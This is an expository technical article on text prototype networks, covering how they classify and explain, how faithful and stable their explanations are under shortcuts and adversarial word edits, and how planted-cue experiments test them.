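# Whether text prototype networks reveal shortcuts and keep their explanations stable under adversarial edits

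## How a text prototype network decides and explains

A text prototype network classifies a passage by comparing it with a small set of learned reference cases called prototypes. Given a film review, it measures how similar the review is to each prototype, then adds up the weighted similarities to classify the review as positive or negative. It explains the decision by showing the training texts that represent the prototypes it used. This is a form of case-based reasoning, which decides a new case by its similarity to earlier ones. Researchers first built such networks for images, and *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming et al., 2019) extended them to sequences such as restaurant reviews, vehicle fault logs and heartbeats.

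Most tools for explaining neural networks use a separate procedure to probe the finished model and estimate which words mattered, and the estimate can miss what the model computed. A prototype network's explanation should, in principle, be more accurate, because the similarities it shows are the same numbers that the network adds up to make its prediction. Das, Gupta and colleagues, in *PROTOTEX*, call such explanations faithful by design, meaning that they reflect the computation that produced the prediction. That claim can be tested when a misleading cue in the training data drives the prediction, or when somebody changes a few words of the input to fool the network. How well the explanation holds up depends on how the network gets from words to a class.

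### One review, step by step

As an example, a toy network with four prototypes classifies the review "The acting is superb but the plot drags." The numbers below are illustrative, and working systems use from about ten to more than a thousand prototypes.

The encoder, a language model such as BERT, turns the review into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can measure the distance between the review and every prototype. It then converts each distance d into a similarity, which Ming and Qu compute as exp(−d²). The similarity is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A distance of 0.47 gives a similarity of about 0.8, and a distance of 1.5 gives about 0.1.

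A final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight for each class and adds up the products. Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*, write the score this way:

score of class c = sum over all prototypes j of (W_cj × M_j)

M_j is the similarity between the input and prototype j, and W_cj is the weight that connects prototype j to class c. Prototype j contributes W_cj × M_j to class c. In the toy network, each prototype has a nonzero weight for one class and a weight of zero for the other.

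| Training text shown for the prototype | Class it supports | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dull story that never gets going" | negative | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.40 |
| "Good actors wasted on a slow script" | negative | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| "Wonderful performances from the whole cast" | positive | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| "Funny from start to finish" | positive | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

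The negative score is 2.20 and the positive score is 1.10. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, giving a 75% probability of negative. Similar published networks display much the same information. For the input "pizza is good but service is extremely slow", Ming and Qu's network displays "good food but worst service" with similarity 0.69 and weight 2.1, and "service is really slow" with similarity 0.30 and weight 1.1. Both count toward the negative class.

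The toy table shows how close the review's vector is to the vector of a text about performances. It doesn't show that the praise for the acting earned the 0.90, or that the complaint about the plot outweighed it. Which words put the vector there depends on the encoder, and the weighted sum doesn't show how the encoder works. Koulogeorge and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own repaired networks. The explanation therefore leaves out the decision basis, the input features that actually determine the prediction, because it covers only the steps after the encoder.

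The most similar prototype in the table, at 0.80, does not contribute the most, but a display that ranks prototypes by similarity alone would still list it first. Koulogeorge and colleagues found this flaw in existing systems.

The systems differ in their weights and in how they compute the similarity M_j. Ming and Qu require all weights to be zero or positive, so a prototype can only add to a class's score. Other designs allow negative weights, so a class can be chosen because the text resembles none of the rival prototypes. M_j can be the inverse of the distance, the negative of the distance, or the cosine of the angle between the vectors. In ProtoTEx (Das and colleagues), it is the raw distance, which grows as the text moves away from the prototype, so a large product does not mean a close match. Contributions are therefore not comparable across systems.

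### What training optimises

Prototypes usually start as random vectors. Training then adjusts them, together with the encoder and the weights, to reduce a total loss. *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) combines four loss terms, and most of the other systems use some variant of them.

- The accuracy term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier. It grows when the network gives the correct label a low probability.
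- For every training text, the clustering term takes the distance to the nearest prototype and averages the results. Reducing it leaves each text with some prototype close by.
- Closeness to training texts, which Sourati and colleagues call the interpretability term, runs the other way. It takes each prototype's distance to its nearest training text.
- The separation term is the average distance between prototypes. It enters the loss with a minus sign, so training spreads the prototypes out.

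Clustering does not guarantee that every prototype is close to a training text. A prototype in a region with no training texts does not increase the clustering term if other prototypes cover the texts. Only the closeness term pulls it toward a point where a real text can fairly represent it.

The separation term is there because prototypes tend to become near-duplicates. When Ming and Qu removed their version, which penalises only pairs closer than a set threshold, a network with 100 prototypes learned many near-duplicates. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) use "separation" for a different term, which pushes a text away from the prototypes of the wrong classes. It does little to keep prototypes of one class distinct, as their experiments show. Their training pulls each text towards K prototypes of its own class. In a network with 1,000 prototypes, the prototypes mapped onto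 the largest number of different training texts at K = 1. As K rose, more prototypes shared a text, while accuracy rose slightly. A network with 1,000 prototypes may therefore have far fewer than 1,000 different texts to show.

Xie and colleagues also varied the weights of the terms on IMDb film reviews. Accuracy peaked when the accuracy term had a weight of 0.3 out of 1. At higher weights, both accuracy and the quality of the displayed prototypes fell. With the accuracy term switched off, the prototypes were useless for the task. So the explanatory terms need not reduce accuracy.

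None of these terms measures whether the clusters make sense to a person. They depend only on labels and distances in the encoder's space, and the encoder changes during training. If an irrelevant feature separates the classes well, a network can satisfy every term with clusters built around that feature.

### How a prototype gets a readable text

A prototype is a vector that can't be translated directly into words, so the systems show a text from the training set in its place. They do this in two ways that look identical on screen.

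The simpler way to show a prototype as text is labelling. After training, the system displays the training text whose vector lies nearest to the prototype and leaves the prototype unchanged. ProtoTEx does this, and so does the network of Xie and colleagues, which searches only texts of the prototype's own class. The other way is projection, which replaces the prototype with the vector of its nearest training text, so the displayed text is the one the network computes with. Xie and colleagues also call their labelling step projection. Ming and Qu project every four training epochs (passes through the data). Labelling leaves some gap between the prototype and the vector of the displayed text, and Koulogeorge and colleagues measured a gap above zero for every prototype they checked in two systems that use labelling.

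The nearest real text may be a worse prototype than the learned vector it replaces, so in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) retrain the final layer after projection to adapt it. They found projection unsuitable for prototypes made of single words in context, and label those instead.

### The main systems and what they display

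Ming and Qu's ProSeNet displays whole training texts or shortened versions of them. It shortens a training review by deleting words while keeping the vector of the remaining text close to the prototype. This cut the average prototype on Yelp restaurant reviews from 20.1 to 15.1 words. ProSeNet classified those reviews, all under 25 words, as positive or negative with 95.5% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the same recurrent encoder without prototypes.

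ProtoTEx puts a prototype layer on a large pretrained language model and explains a decision by showing the whole training examples nearest to the prototypes that influenced it. Das and colleagues built it to detect propaganda in news text. It can reserve one prototype for the negative class, because ordinary news differs from propaganda mainly by lacking propaganda's features.

The proto-lm network of Xie and colleagues assigns the same number of prototypes to each class. It also shows whole training texts and highlights words in them according to an attention layer, which learns how much each word counts towards the text's vector.

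Friedrich and colleagues' network, Proto-Trex, has a sentence-level version, which displays a complete training sequence, and a word-level version, which displays short groups of words. Users can add prototypes and remove or replace those they find unsuitable.

*Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) presents ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of the input to its single most similar prototype and feeds the sequence of matches to an LSTM, a network that processes items in order. The explanation is a trajectory that shows which prototype each sentence resembles and how the sentiment changes from one sentence to the next. The weighted sum above does not apply directly, because the similarities pass through the LSTM before the model predicts a class, but the reader has only about 20 prototypes to learn.

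*This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPatient, which predicts diagnoses from clinical notes. It bases each prediction on the parts of a note that resemble a prototypical patient, and those parts serve as the justification. According to Koulogeorge and colleagues, ProtoPatient keeps one prototype per diagnosis, has no class weights, and trains only on the accuracy term.

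For each prototype, *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) extracts the most relevant span of the input, a stretch of text shorter than a sentence, and shows it beside training sentences that the prototype aligns with. In one IMDb review, the span about "great actors" has the highest similarity (0.730, with a weight of 0.931), but "highly entertaining flick" contributes slightly more because its weight is higher (0.985, with a similarity of 0.708). Seeing the matched span helps a reader more than seeing a whole review, but it doesn't show which words in the span influenced its vector. Wei and Zhu nudge prototypes towards an average of three nearby training sentences, so the displayed sentences are close to the prototype vector used in the prediction but may not match it exactly.

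Prototypes can also explain a model that does not contain them. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, by Wei, Fazli and Zhu, trains a separate prototype model to agree with a large language model and uses it to explain the language model's decisions. The prototypes' contributions are exact for the prototype model, but they apply to the language model only to the extent that the two models work alike.

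### Shortcuts and adversarial edits

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Suppose many reviewers in a film dataset end with a mark out of ten, and nearly every text containing "9/10" is labelled "positive". A classifier can score well by relying on the mark, but it would then label "9/10 for the costumes, though I left halfway through" as positive. Friedrich and colleagues call such cases "Clever-Hans moments", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was watching its questioner's face. They hope that users who inspect prototypes will catch this behaviour early.

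Whether users can catch a shortcut depends on what the prototypes look like. Wei and Zhu warn that biases in the training data may show up in ProtoLens's prototypes. If they do, a reader may notice, for example, that all five displayed reviews contain "9/10". The shortcut is harder to catch when the encoder responds to the rating but the displayed reviews also contain plenty of ordinary praise, because the reader will take the praise as the reason for the decision. To study this in controlled experiments, researchers plant a shortcut themselves so that they know the true basis of the decision.

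An adversarial edit is a small change to a text that is meant to preserve its meaning but change the model's output. Sourati and colleagues give the example of "embarrassingly foolish", in which an attack replaces an "l" with the digit 1 and an "o" with a zero. A person can still read the phrase easily, but the encoder receives different word fragments. Other attacks replace whole words with near-synonyms, such as "breeze" with "wind". Robustness is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack turns into errors, with a lower rate meaning a more robust model. Sourati and colleagues found that prototype networks had lower attack success rates than the same encoders with an ordinary classifier on top.

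Adversarial edits meant to preserve a text's meaning can still change it. For example, a careless synonym can turn a lukewarm review into a hostile one, and in that case a classifier should change its answer.

A shortcut is a pattern in the training data that the network has learned to rely on, whereas an adversarial edit changes a single input. The most direct way to expose a shortcut is also to edit an input, such as by deleting "9/10" from a review while leaving the opinion intact and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

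### Four outcomes of a stress test

Both the prediction and the displayed prototypes can be compared before and after any such edit. A common measure for the prototypes is top-k overlap, the share of the k prototypes shown before the edit that are still shown after it. The table applies when the edit preserves the task-relevant meaning and the original prediction was correct.

| Prediction | Displayed prototypes | What a reader sees | Reassuring? |
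|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | unchanged | same answer, same cases | partly; the decision basis may have moved, or may have been a shortcut all along |
| unchanged | changed | same answer, different cases | no, unless the new texts are near-copies of the old |
| changed | changed | new answer, new cases | for the explanation, to a degree; for the classifier, no |
| changed | unchanged | new answer, same cases | no |

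The clearest failure is a changed prediction with unchanged prototypes, since the same cases now support opposite answers. This can happen without any unusual malfunction. Suppose the toy network displays its three most similar prototypes, and an edit changes the similarities in the first table, from top to bottom, to 0.45, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.20. The negative score falls to 1.40, the positive score rises to 1.75, and the prediction flips, but the three displayed texts stay the same. Readers would miss the shift if the display listed only the texts, but would see it if the display also included similarities and weights.

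When an edit changes both the prediction and the prototypes, the classifier has failed, but the explanation has changed too. This is useful to someone monitoring the system, because an odd set of prototypes can serve as a warning. However, the new prototypes may tell the reader only that the prediction changed, which the output already showed, and not why. For example, if an edit deletes "9/10", the network may show unfavourable reviews instead of favourable ones, without any that point to the rating.

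An edit that changes the prototypes but not the prediction is harder to judge. If several prototypes are near-duplicates, as Ming and Qu observed without their separation term, an edit can replace one with another, and top-k overlap drops although the reader sees almost the same text. Comparing the displayed texts rather than the prototypes' index numbers removes part of the problem. If the new texts do differ in substance, two versions of one review get the same prediction on different grounds, and the reader has no reason to prefer either set.

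An edit may also leave both the predicted class and the prototypes unchanged. A sound network should behave this way, but some unsound ones do too. Suppose the review "Superb acting, 9/10" is changed to "Sterling acting, 9/10". Before the edit, the word "superb" may have been the main reason the review's vector lay near the favourable prototypes. If the encoder handles "sterling" poorly, the rating "9/10" may now be the only reason, so the basis of the decision has moved from the opinion to the shortcut. A network that relied on the rating from the start would appear even more stable, because rewording the opinion could not affect it, and it would pass every test that leaves "9/10" in place. Comparing the outputs before and after the edit cannot distinguish these networks from one that weighs the opinion. An experimenter can distinguish them by deleting the rating from both versions of the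 review and comparing how far the positive score falls.

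## What the arithmetic allows an explanation to hide

Koulogeorge and colleagues checked the claim that text prototype networks are faithful by design against the published formulas of ProtoTEx, proto-lm and ProtoPatient. They found that the displayed explanations do not match the sums behind the predictions. ProtoTEx and proto-lm both claim to show the most influential prototypes, but they rank prototypes only by nearness to the input and ignore the class weights.

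Negative weights make it hard to assign influence to individual prototypes, even with all the numbers available. Suppose the positive class scores 0.20, all from one prototype. The negative class gets +0.20 from a second prototype and −0.45 from a third, for a total of −0.25. Positive wins by 0.45, and the third prototype accounts for the whole margin because the other two cancel out. Yet a list of the prototypes that add to the positive score would omit it. Koulogeorge and colleagues found this pattern in a five-prototype ProtoTEx model that rates film sentences on a five-point scale.

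The displayed text is a separate problem, because a text that only labels a prototype does not enter the calculation. This undermines an earlier test of proto-lm, in which Xie and colleagues removed the top prototypes from the final layer to see how far the prediction fell, then kept only those prototypes to see how well it held up. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that the reader sees the neighbouring training texts, which played no part in the experiment. The test showed, unsurprisingly, that the prototypes matter to the sum, but it did not establish whether the displayed texts represent them fairly.

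### Two repairs and their price

The fix for ranking is to show the k prototypes with the largest contributions W_cj × M_j to the predicted class c, and to forbid negative weights. In proto-lm, Koulogeorge and colleagues set every weight between a prototype and a rival class to zero. In ProtoTEx, they replace any negative weight with zero each time the network runs. ProtoPatient has no class weights, so it needed no such change.

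The repair for the text is projection, applied once after training. Koulogeorge and colleagues compared the accuracy of the three systems with and without the two repairs, on up to five encoders and five tasks.

| System | Average change reported (points) | Average of the published cells | Largest single gain | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | +0.72 | +9.7 | −5.5 |
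| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | −3.12 | +2.3 | −14.5 |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | +0.74 | +4.3 | −4.1 |

Two of the reported averages differ slightly from those calculated from the individual results, but the overall pattern is the same. The averages also hide large differences between results. Proto-lm's average gain depends largely on one result, a jump from 84.3% to 94.0% with BERT on a cancer-literature task. Without it, the average gain is about 0.3 points. ProtoTEx loses about 5 points on average with BERT, RoBERTa and BART, but only about 0.6 with ELECTRA and Llama-2. Its BERT version fell from 66.7% to 53.0% on a two-way entailment task, where guessing gets about half right. The published results have no error bars, so changes of under a point mean little.

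Koulogeorge and colleagues suspect that ProtoTEx suffers because its prototypes aren't assigned to classes before training. A prototype that has learned to support one class can be projected onto a training text of another class, and its weights then support a class the text doesn't belong to. For proto-lm, they allowed projection only onto texts of the prototype's own class. ProtoTEx also uses raw distance as M_j, so ranking by contribution, taken literally, would put a text that doesn't resemble the input at the top of the list. The ranking would be correct, but a reader who expects similar cases would misread it.

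Accuracy usually dropped sharply when projection had to match many prototypes to a small pool of training texts, but it held when the pool was ample. Networks trained on short sentences about films also classified longer IMDb reviews and tweets better with the repairs than without. However, the claim that the repairs improve faithfulness rests on how the repaired networks are built. Koulogeorge and colleagues did not measure faithfulness because they think no suitable measure exists for explanations made of whole examples.

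Whether to ban negative evidence is not fully settled. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) studied the question on images in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. They point out that most prototype networks are an encoder followed by a radial basis function (RBF) network, an old type of classifier that adds up weighted scores which fall with distance from a set of centres. They also give an example of misleading weights, in which an image network called PIPNet classifies a photograph of a fish crow as a raven. The most similar component, a patch of feathers, correctly points to the crow, but a less similar one, a hooked beak, has a larger weight and determines the classification.

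The two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same arithmetic. Koulogeorge and colleagues leave the weights large and change the display to match them. Saralajew and colleagues want to control the weights so that the most similar prototypes decide the class. They also keep the absence of a feature as evidence. For example, a bird can count as a flycatcher partly because it lacks a cardinal's broad beak.

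Classification-by-Components, an earlier model from the same line of work, can give a class a score of 1 on almost no evidence. For each class, it assigns every component three probabilities: that its presence counts in favour, that its absence does, and that it is irrelevant. The class score is the evidence that agrees with the input, divided by all the evidence that is not irrelevant. Take a single component that the input clearly contains. If its presence counts with probability 0.9 and it is irrelevant with probability 0.1, the score is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If those probabilities are 0.009 and 0.991, the score is 0.009/0.009 = 1. The score is the maximum in both cases, even though the component is almost wholly irrelevant according to the second explanation. Saralajew and colleagues list this among the model's contradictory explanations.

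Their fix drops the irrelevance option and gives each class a fixed total weight to divide among the components. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, this version reached 87.8% accuracy, against 84.3% for PIPNet, whose weights are positive but unlimited in size. When they kept the fixed total and allowed only positive evidence, accuracy fell to 28.6%. Evidently, either constraint alone allows high accuracy on this benchmark, but the two together do not. None of the work discussed here includes the same comparison on text.

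### A flipped prediction with the same nearest prototype

A small example shows what ranking by contribution can fix. A network has two classes, A and B, and three prototypes. An edit to the input changes its similarities to the prototypes as follows.

| Prototype | Weight for A | Weight for B | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
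| P3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Before the edit, class A scores 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 and class B scores 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.54. After it, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.45 + 0.42 = 0.87. The prediction flips from A to B, but P1 is the nearest prototype both times. Showing the nearest training text as the explanation would justify B with a text that supports only A.

If the display ranks prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class, it shows P1 (0.90) before the edit and P2 and P3 (0.45 and 0.42) after it. The reader sees that the basis for the prediction has changed and that two moderate resemblances together outweighed a strong one. The ranking has to be for the predicted class because P1 still has the largest single product after the edit (0.80) and would top a list covering all classes.

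*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an image version of this failure. An illustrative network uses five prototypes to separate emperor penguins from royal penguins. Two inputs match the "royal beak" prototype most strongly, each with a similarity of 8. One scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. The other also resembles the emperor prototypes, and scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. Both come with the explanation that the picture shows a royal beak, which makes no sense for the bird labelled emperor. Ranking the prototypes by contribution would show the emperor's yellow neck patch, which adds 70 to its score.

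The repair is weaker when classes share a prototype, which positive weights allow. Suppose prototype P1 has weight 1.0 for class A and 0.9 for class B, and P2 has weight 0.5 for B only. If a text's similarity is 0.9 to P1 and 0.1 to P2, A wins by 0.90 to 0.86. If an edit raises the similarity to P2 to 0.3 and changes nothing else, B wins by 0.96 to 0.90. P1 contributes most to the winning class both times, so an explanation that shows only the top prototype stays the same while the prediction changes.

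A prototype favours one class over another by the difference between its contributions to them. For P1, this difference stays at 0.09 in favour of A. For P2, it rises from 0.05 to 0.15 in favour of B, which is the change a reader needs to see. The repaired proto-lm avoids the problem because each of its prototypes supports a single class, but the problem can still occur in the repaired ProtoTEx.

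Soria and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if every input that fits the displayed facts would get the same label. In the three-prototype example, if the display before the edit shows only that P1 is the most similar, at 0.90, the other two similarities could be anything up to 0.90. B could then score as much as 1.08, above A's 0.90, so the label is not settled. Also showing that P2 is second, at 0.50, limits P3 to at most 0.50 and B to at most 0.60, so two prototypes are sufficient. After the edit, P1 and P2 are not sufficient, and the reader needs all three, because P3 could be anywhere between 0 and 0.75, which puts B between 0.45 and 0.90 against A's 0.80.

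Soria and colleagues applied this procedure to trained image networks, adding the next most similar prototype until the label was certain. The usual display shows ten prototypes, but the average number needed was about 25 for car models and 239 for bird species. It fell below ten only for handwritten digits. Wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones. For cars, the average was about 12 for correct predictions and 141 for wrong ones, so a long sufficient explanation may be a warning sign.

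*Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other designs. On bird images, a network with mostly zero and otherwise positive weights needed 18 prototypes on average to fix the label, while the older standard design needed 314. This also supports the case for positive weights. Text networks with 20 prototypes in total can't need hundreds, but they share the weighted sum that creates the gap between the top few prototypes and enough to fix the label.

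### A cue and an opinion in one number

Both repairs apply after the encoder. Even when a network fully implements them, with positive weights, ranking by contribution, and projection, an encoder that mixes a shortcut with the real signal can produce an explanation that hides the basis for the decision.

Let the encoder turn a film review into a single number,

e = 0.3s + 0.7t

where s is the sentiment of the prose (+1 favourable, −1 unfavourable) and t is a rating cue (+1 for "9/10", −1 for "2/10"). In the training data, opinion and rating always agree, so every favourable review sits at e = 1 and every unfavourable one at e = −1. Place one prototype at each point, with a weight of 1 for its class. The network classifies all its training texts correctly, and each text coincides with its prototype. The clustering and closeness terms are therefore zero, the lowest they can go, and nothing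 in training penalises the reliance on the rating.

Now classify two new reviews.

| Review | s | t | e | Distance to positive prototype | Distance to negative prototype | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable prose, "9/10" | +1 | +1 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | positive |
| unfavourable prose, "9/10" | −1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | positive |

Both reviews get the same label and the same displayed prototype, for example "A joy from start to finish, 9/10". In the favourable review, the opinion and the rating both support "positive". In the unfavourable one, only the rating does, and the opinion counts against it. With the similarity exp(−d²), the display shows 1.00 for the favourable review and 0.70 for the unfavourable one. A reader can see that the second match is weaker, but not that the mismatch is in the opinion.

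The favourable review's explanation is no safer, though it looks perfect. A sound network could have an encoder with the coefficients swapped, e = 0.7s + 0.3t. It would also put favourable reviews with "9/10" at exactly 1, fit the same training data without error, and show the same prototype with the same similarity and contribution. The explanation would therefore be identical even though this network follows the prose instead of the rating. Replacing "9/10" with "2/10" reveals the difference, because e falls to −0.4 in the network that follows the rating and to +0.4 in the other.

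Real encoders output hundreds of numbers and don't add features so neatly. They might encode opinion and rating separately, so the unfavourable review could be encoded near a different prototype. The example proves that a fully repaired network can hide a shortcut, but only experiments can show how often trained networks do.

### How far a text can move before its nearest prototype changes

Some stability does come free with the geometry. List the distances from the input's vector to the prototypes in order, d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃ and so on, and let an edit move the vector by a distance δ. By the triangle inequality (one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together), no distance can change by more than δ. After the edit, therefore,

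distance to the old nearest prototype ≤ d₁ + δ

distance to any other prototype ≥ d₂ − δ

The old nearest prototype stays nearest as long as d₁ + δ < d₂ − δ, which rearranges to

δ < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

If the input's vector moves by δ, the nearest prototype cannot change as long as δ is less than half the gap between the two smallest distances to prototypes. Similarly, if an explanation shows the k nearest prototypes, that set stays the same, and top-k overlap is 100%, when δ is less than half the gap between the k-th smallest distance and the next.

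The bound is often small because the gap between an input's distances to two prototypes can never exceed the distance between the prototypes. If the prototypes are near-duplicates, the gap is tiny and a trivial edit can swap one for the other. The bound does not carry over directly to networks that compare vectors by cosine, because one minus the cosine does not obey the triangle inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, it gives 1 from the first to the last, but the two 45-degree steps add up to only about 0.59. The angle does obey the inequality, so the bound holds with angles in place of distances.

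If an edit moves the text's vector by less than half the gap between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest prototypes, the nearest prototype cannot change, but it can also stay the same after a larger move. In the three-prototype example, if the similarities are exp(−d²), the distances to P1, P2 and P3 are about 0.32, 0.83 and 0.96 before the edit, so half the gap is 0.25. After the edit they are 0.47, 0.54 and 0.60. The distance to P3 fell by 0.36, so the vector moved at least that far, yet P1 stayed nearest.

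The prediction still flipped, so a label computed from a weighted sum needs its own bound. The function exp(−d²) never changes faster than about 0.86 per unit of distance. If the vector moves by δ, each similarity changes by at most 0.86δ, and A's lead over B changes by at most 0.86δ times the sum of the weight differences, here 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. A led by 0.36, so it was sure to win if the vector moved less than 0.36 / (0.86 × 2.2), or about 0.19. In this network, the label is less secure than the nearest prototype.

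### What a robustness guarantee covers

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's output. Prototype classifiers are unusually easy to certify with the half-gap argument. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) study classifiers that use no weighted sum and give each input the label of its nearest prototype. They prove that the label stays the same if the input moves by less than half the gap between its distance to the nearest prototype of another class and its distance to the nearest prototype of its own class.

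The shift needed to change an input's label is at least as large as the shift needed to change its nearest prototype, and can be much larger. Suppose an input is at distances 0.50 and 0.52 from two prototypes of its own class, and 1.10 from the nearest prototype of another class. Its label is guaranteed for shifts of up to 0.30, but its nearest prototype is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts of up to 0.01. A certified classifier of this kind may therefore show the reader a different prototype after almost any edit, even while the guarantee on the label holds.

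Saralajew and colleagues extend certification to weighted sums, including RBF networks with positive weights that add up to one for each class. Their guarantee grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the winning class's score to the runner-up's. It is valid but cautious. For the favourable review with "9/10" in the one-number example, it covers movements up to about 0.39, but the label stays the same for any movement below 1.

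Tests on handwritten digits, run without an encoder, show this caution. The classifier trained for robustness got 87.8% of digits right, and 62.8% under a strong set of attacks of a fixed size, but only 15.2% could be certified at that size. A plain nearest-prototype classifier was less accurate, at 80.5%, but easier to certify, at 32.3%. Much of the robustness observed in these classifiers is therefore unproven. Saralajew and colleagues say it is unclear why even the classifiers they had not trained for robustness withstood attacks so well.

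When a network has an encoder, the proof covers only movements of the vector in the encoder's space. It doesn't limit how far a change to the input moves that vector, and an encoder can turn a tiny input change into a large movement. Khalid and Paaßen's *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* closes this gap for images by requiring the encoder to be L-Lipschitz, which means the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. If the classifier's label is safe for movements up to ε in the encoder's space, then the whole network's label is safe for input changes up to ε/L, since such a change moves the vector by at most L × ε/L = ε. With a margin of ε = 0.25, the label is guaranteed for input changes up to 0.25 if L = 1, but only up to 0.005 if L = 50.

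To push the encoder towards this condition, Khalid and Paaßen add random noise to each training image and penalise the network when the output moves further than allowed. On three image datasets, a prototype classifier trained this way was the most robust to a simple one-step attack. Khalid and Paaßen still judge the result "not satisfactory for interpretability", because changes a person would ignore still flipped the output.

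Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, repeated the test with stronger attacks. On handwritten digits, the combined model kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that reduced the unconstrained models' accuracy to almost zero. They call this robustness empirical, not certified. The training checks the Lipschitz condition only at sampled points, so the theorem's premise may not hold between those points.

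These certificates are hard to apply to text. An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest change to a sentence is a different character or word, which may move its encoding a long way. One can run the encoder on every permitted edit and compare each movement with the half-gap. This is feasible for single-word changes but infeasible when all words may change at once, because a 20-word review with ten substitutes per word has 11²⁰ versions, more than 10²⁰. Running the encoder on an edited text also makes the bound unnecessary, since it already gives the new prediction. Measured attack success rates show how well text networks withstand actual attacks.

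A perfect certificate for a text network would cover the label and, with the half-gap bound, the displayed prototype as well. For explanations that instead rate each input feature by how strongly the output responds to it, *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) already provides a guarantee that small input changes move the explanation only by a bounded amount.

This arithmetic does not show what the network bases its decision on. In the one-number example, the favourable review with "9/10" has a half-gap of 1. Reversing the opinion and keeping the rating moves e by only 0.6, so the certificate covers the edited review and guarantees the label "positive" for a text that pans the film. A network that follows the prose, with coefficients of 0.7 for the opinion and 0.3 for the rating instead of the reverse, gets the same certificate for the original review. Both encoders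 have the Lipschitz constant √(0.3² + 0.7²), about 0.76, so the theorem of Khalid and Paaßen assigns both networks the same safe radius around that review, 1/0.76 or about 1.31, although one of them follows the rating whenever it conflicts with the reviewer's opinion.

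## Experiments that plant a known cue

In the one-number example, two networks gave identical explanations although one followed the prose and the other the rating. Judging whether an explanation is right requires knowing which feature drove the decision, and nobody knows this for reviews collected from the web. An experimenter can create a case where the feature is known by adding a cue to the training texts that correlates with the label, training the classifier, and confirming that its predictions follow the cue. An explanation that doesn't point to the cue is then known to be wrong.

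### Two checks that establish the right answer

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a protocol for testing salience methods, which score each word of an input by its importance to the prediction. They used short sentences from film reviews, full IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with artificial examples. To make each example, they sampled a real text, inserted made-up tokens that do not occur in the original data, and set the label according to those tokens, regardless of the rest of the text.

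The experiments used three kinds of planted cue. With a single-token cue, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". With a token in context, the same tokens count only if another special token is present. With an ordered pair, both class tokens appear in every artificial text, and whichever comes first sets the label. The two-token cues imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which neither the "3" nor the "10" predicts anything alone.

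Before testing any explanation, Bastings and colleagues checked that the model had learned to rely on the planted cue. They used a test set where every text carries the cue and the cue decides the label. BERT trained on the original data mixed with planted examples scored at least 99.7% on this set for all nine combinations of dataset and cue. The same model trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance, so nothing else in the texts gave away the label. On ordinary test data, the planted examples lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a developer who watched only that figure would have noticed almost nothing.

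They then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belong to the cue, using the top word for single-token cues and the top two for the others. The table gives the lowest and highest precision over the nine combinations.

| Salience method | How it scores a word | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | size of the output's response to small changes in the word's vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
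| Gradient, mean | the same response, averaged over the vector's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | the response multiplied by the word's vector | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, best setting on average | responses added up along a path from an empty input | 0.47–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | a simple model fitted to predictions on copies with words masked | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

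The best method for BERT was mediocre for the LSTM, where it found about half the tokens in a two-token cue. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its length turned an almost perfect method into a poor one. Gradient times input found every single-token cue in the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in one of the two-token cues. All these figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences mean little. The large ones matter for tests of prototype networks, because they show that success with one encoder and a one-word cue is weak evidence of success with another encoder or a two-word cue.

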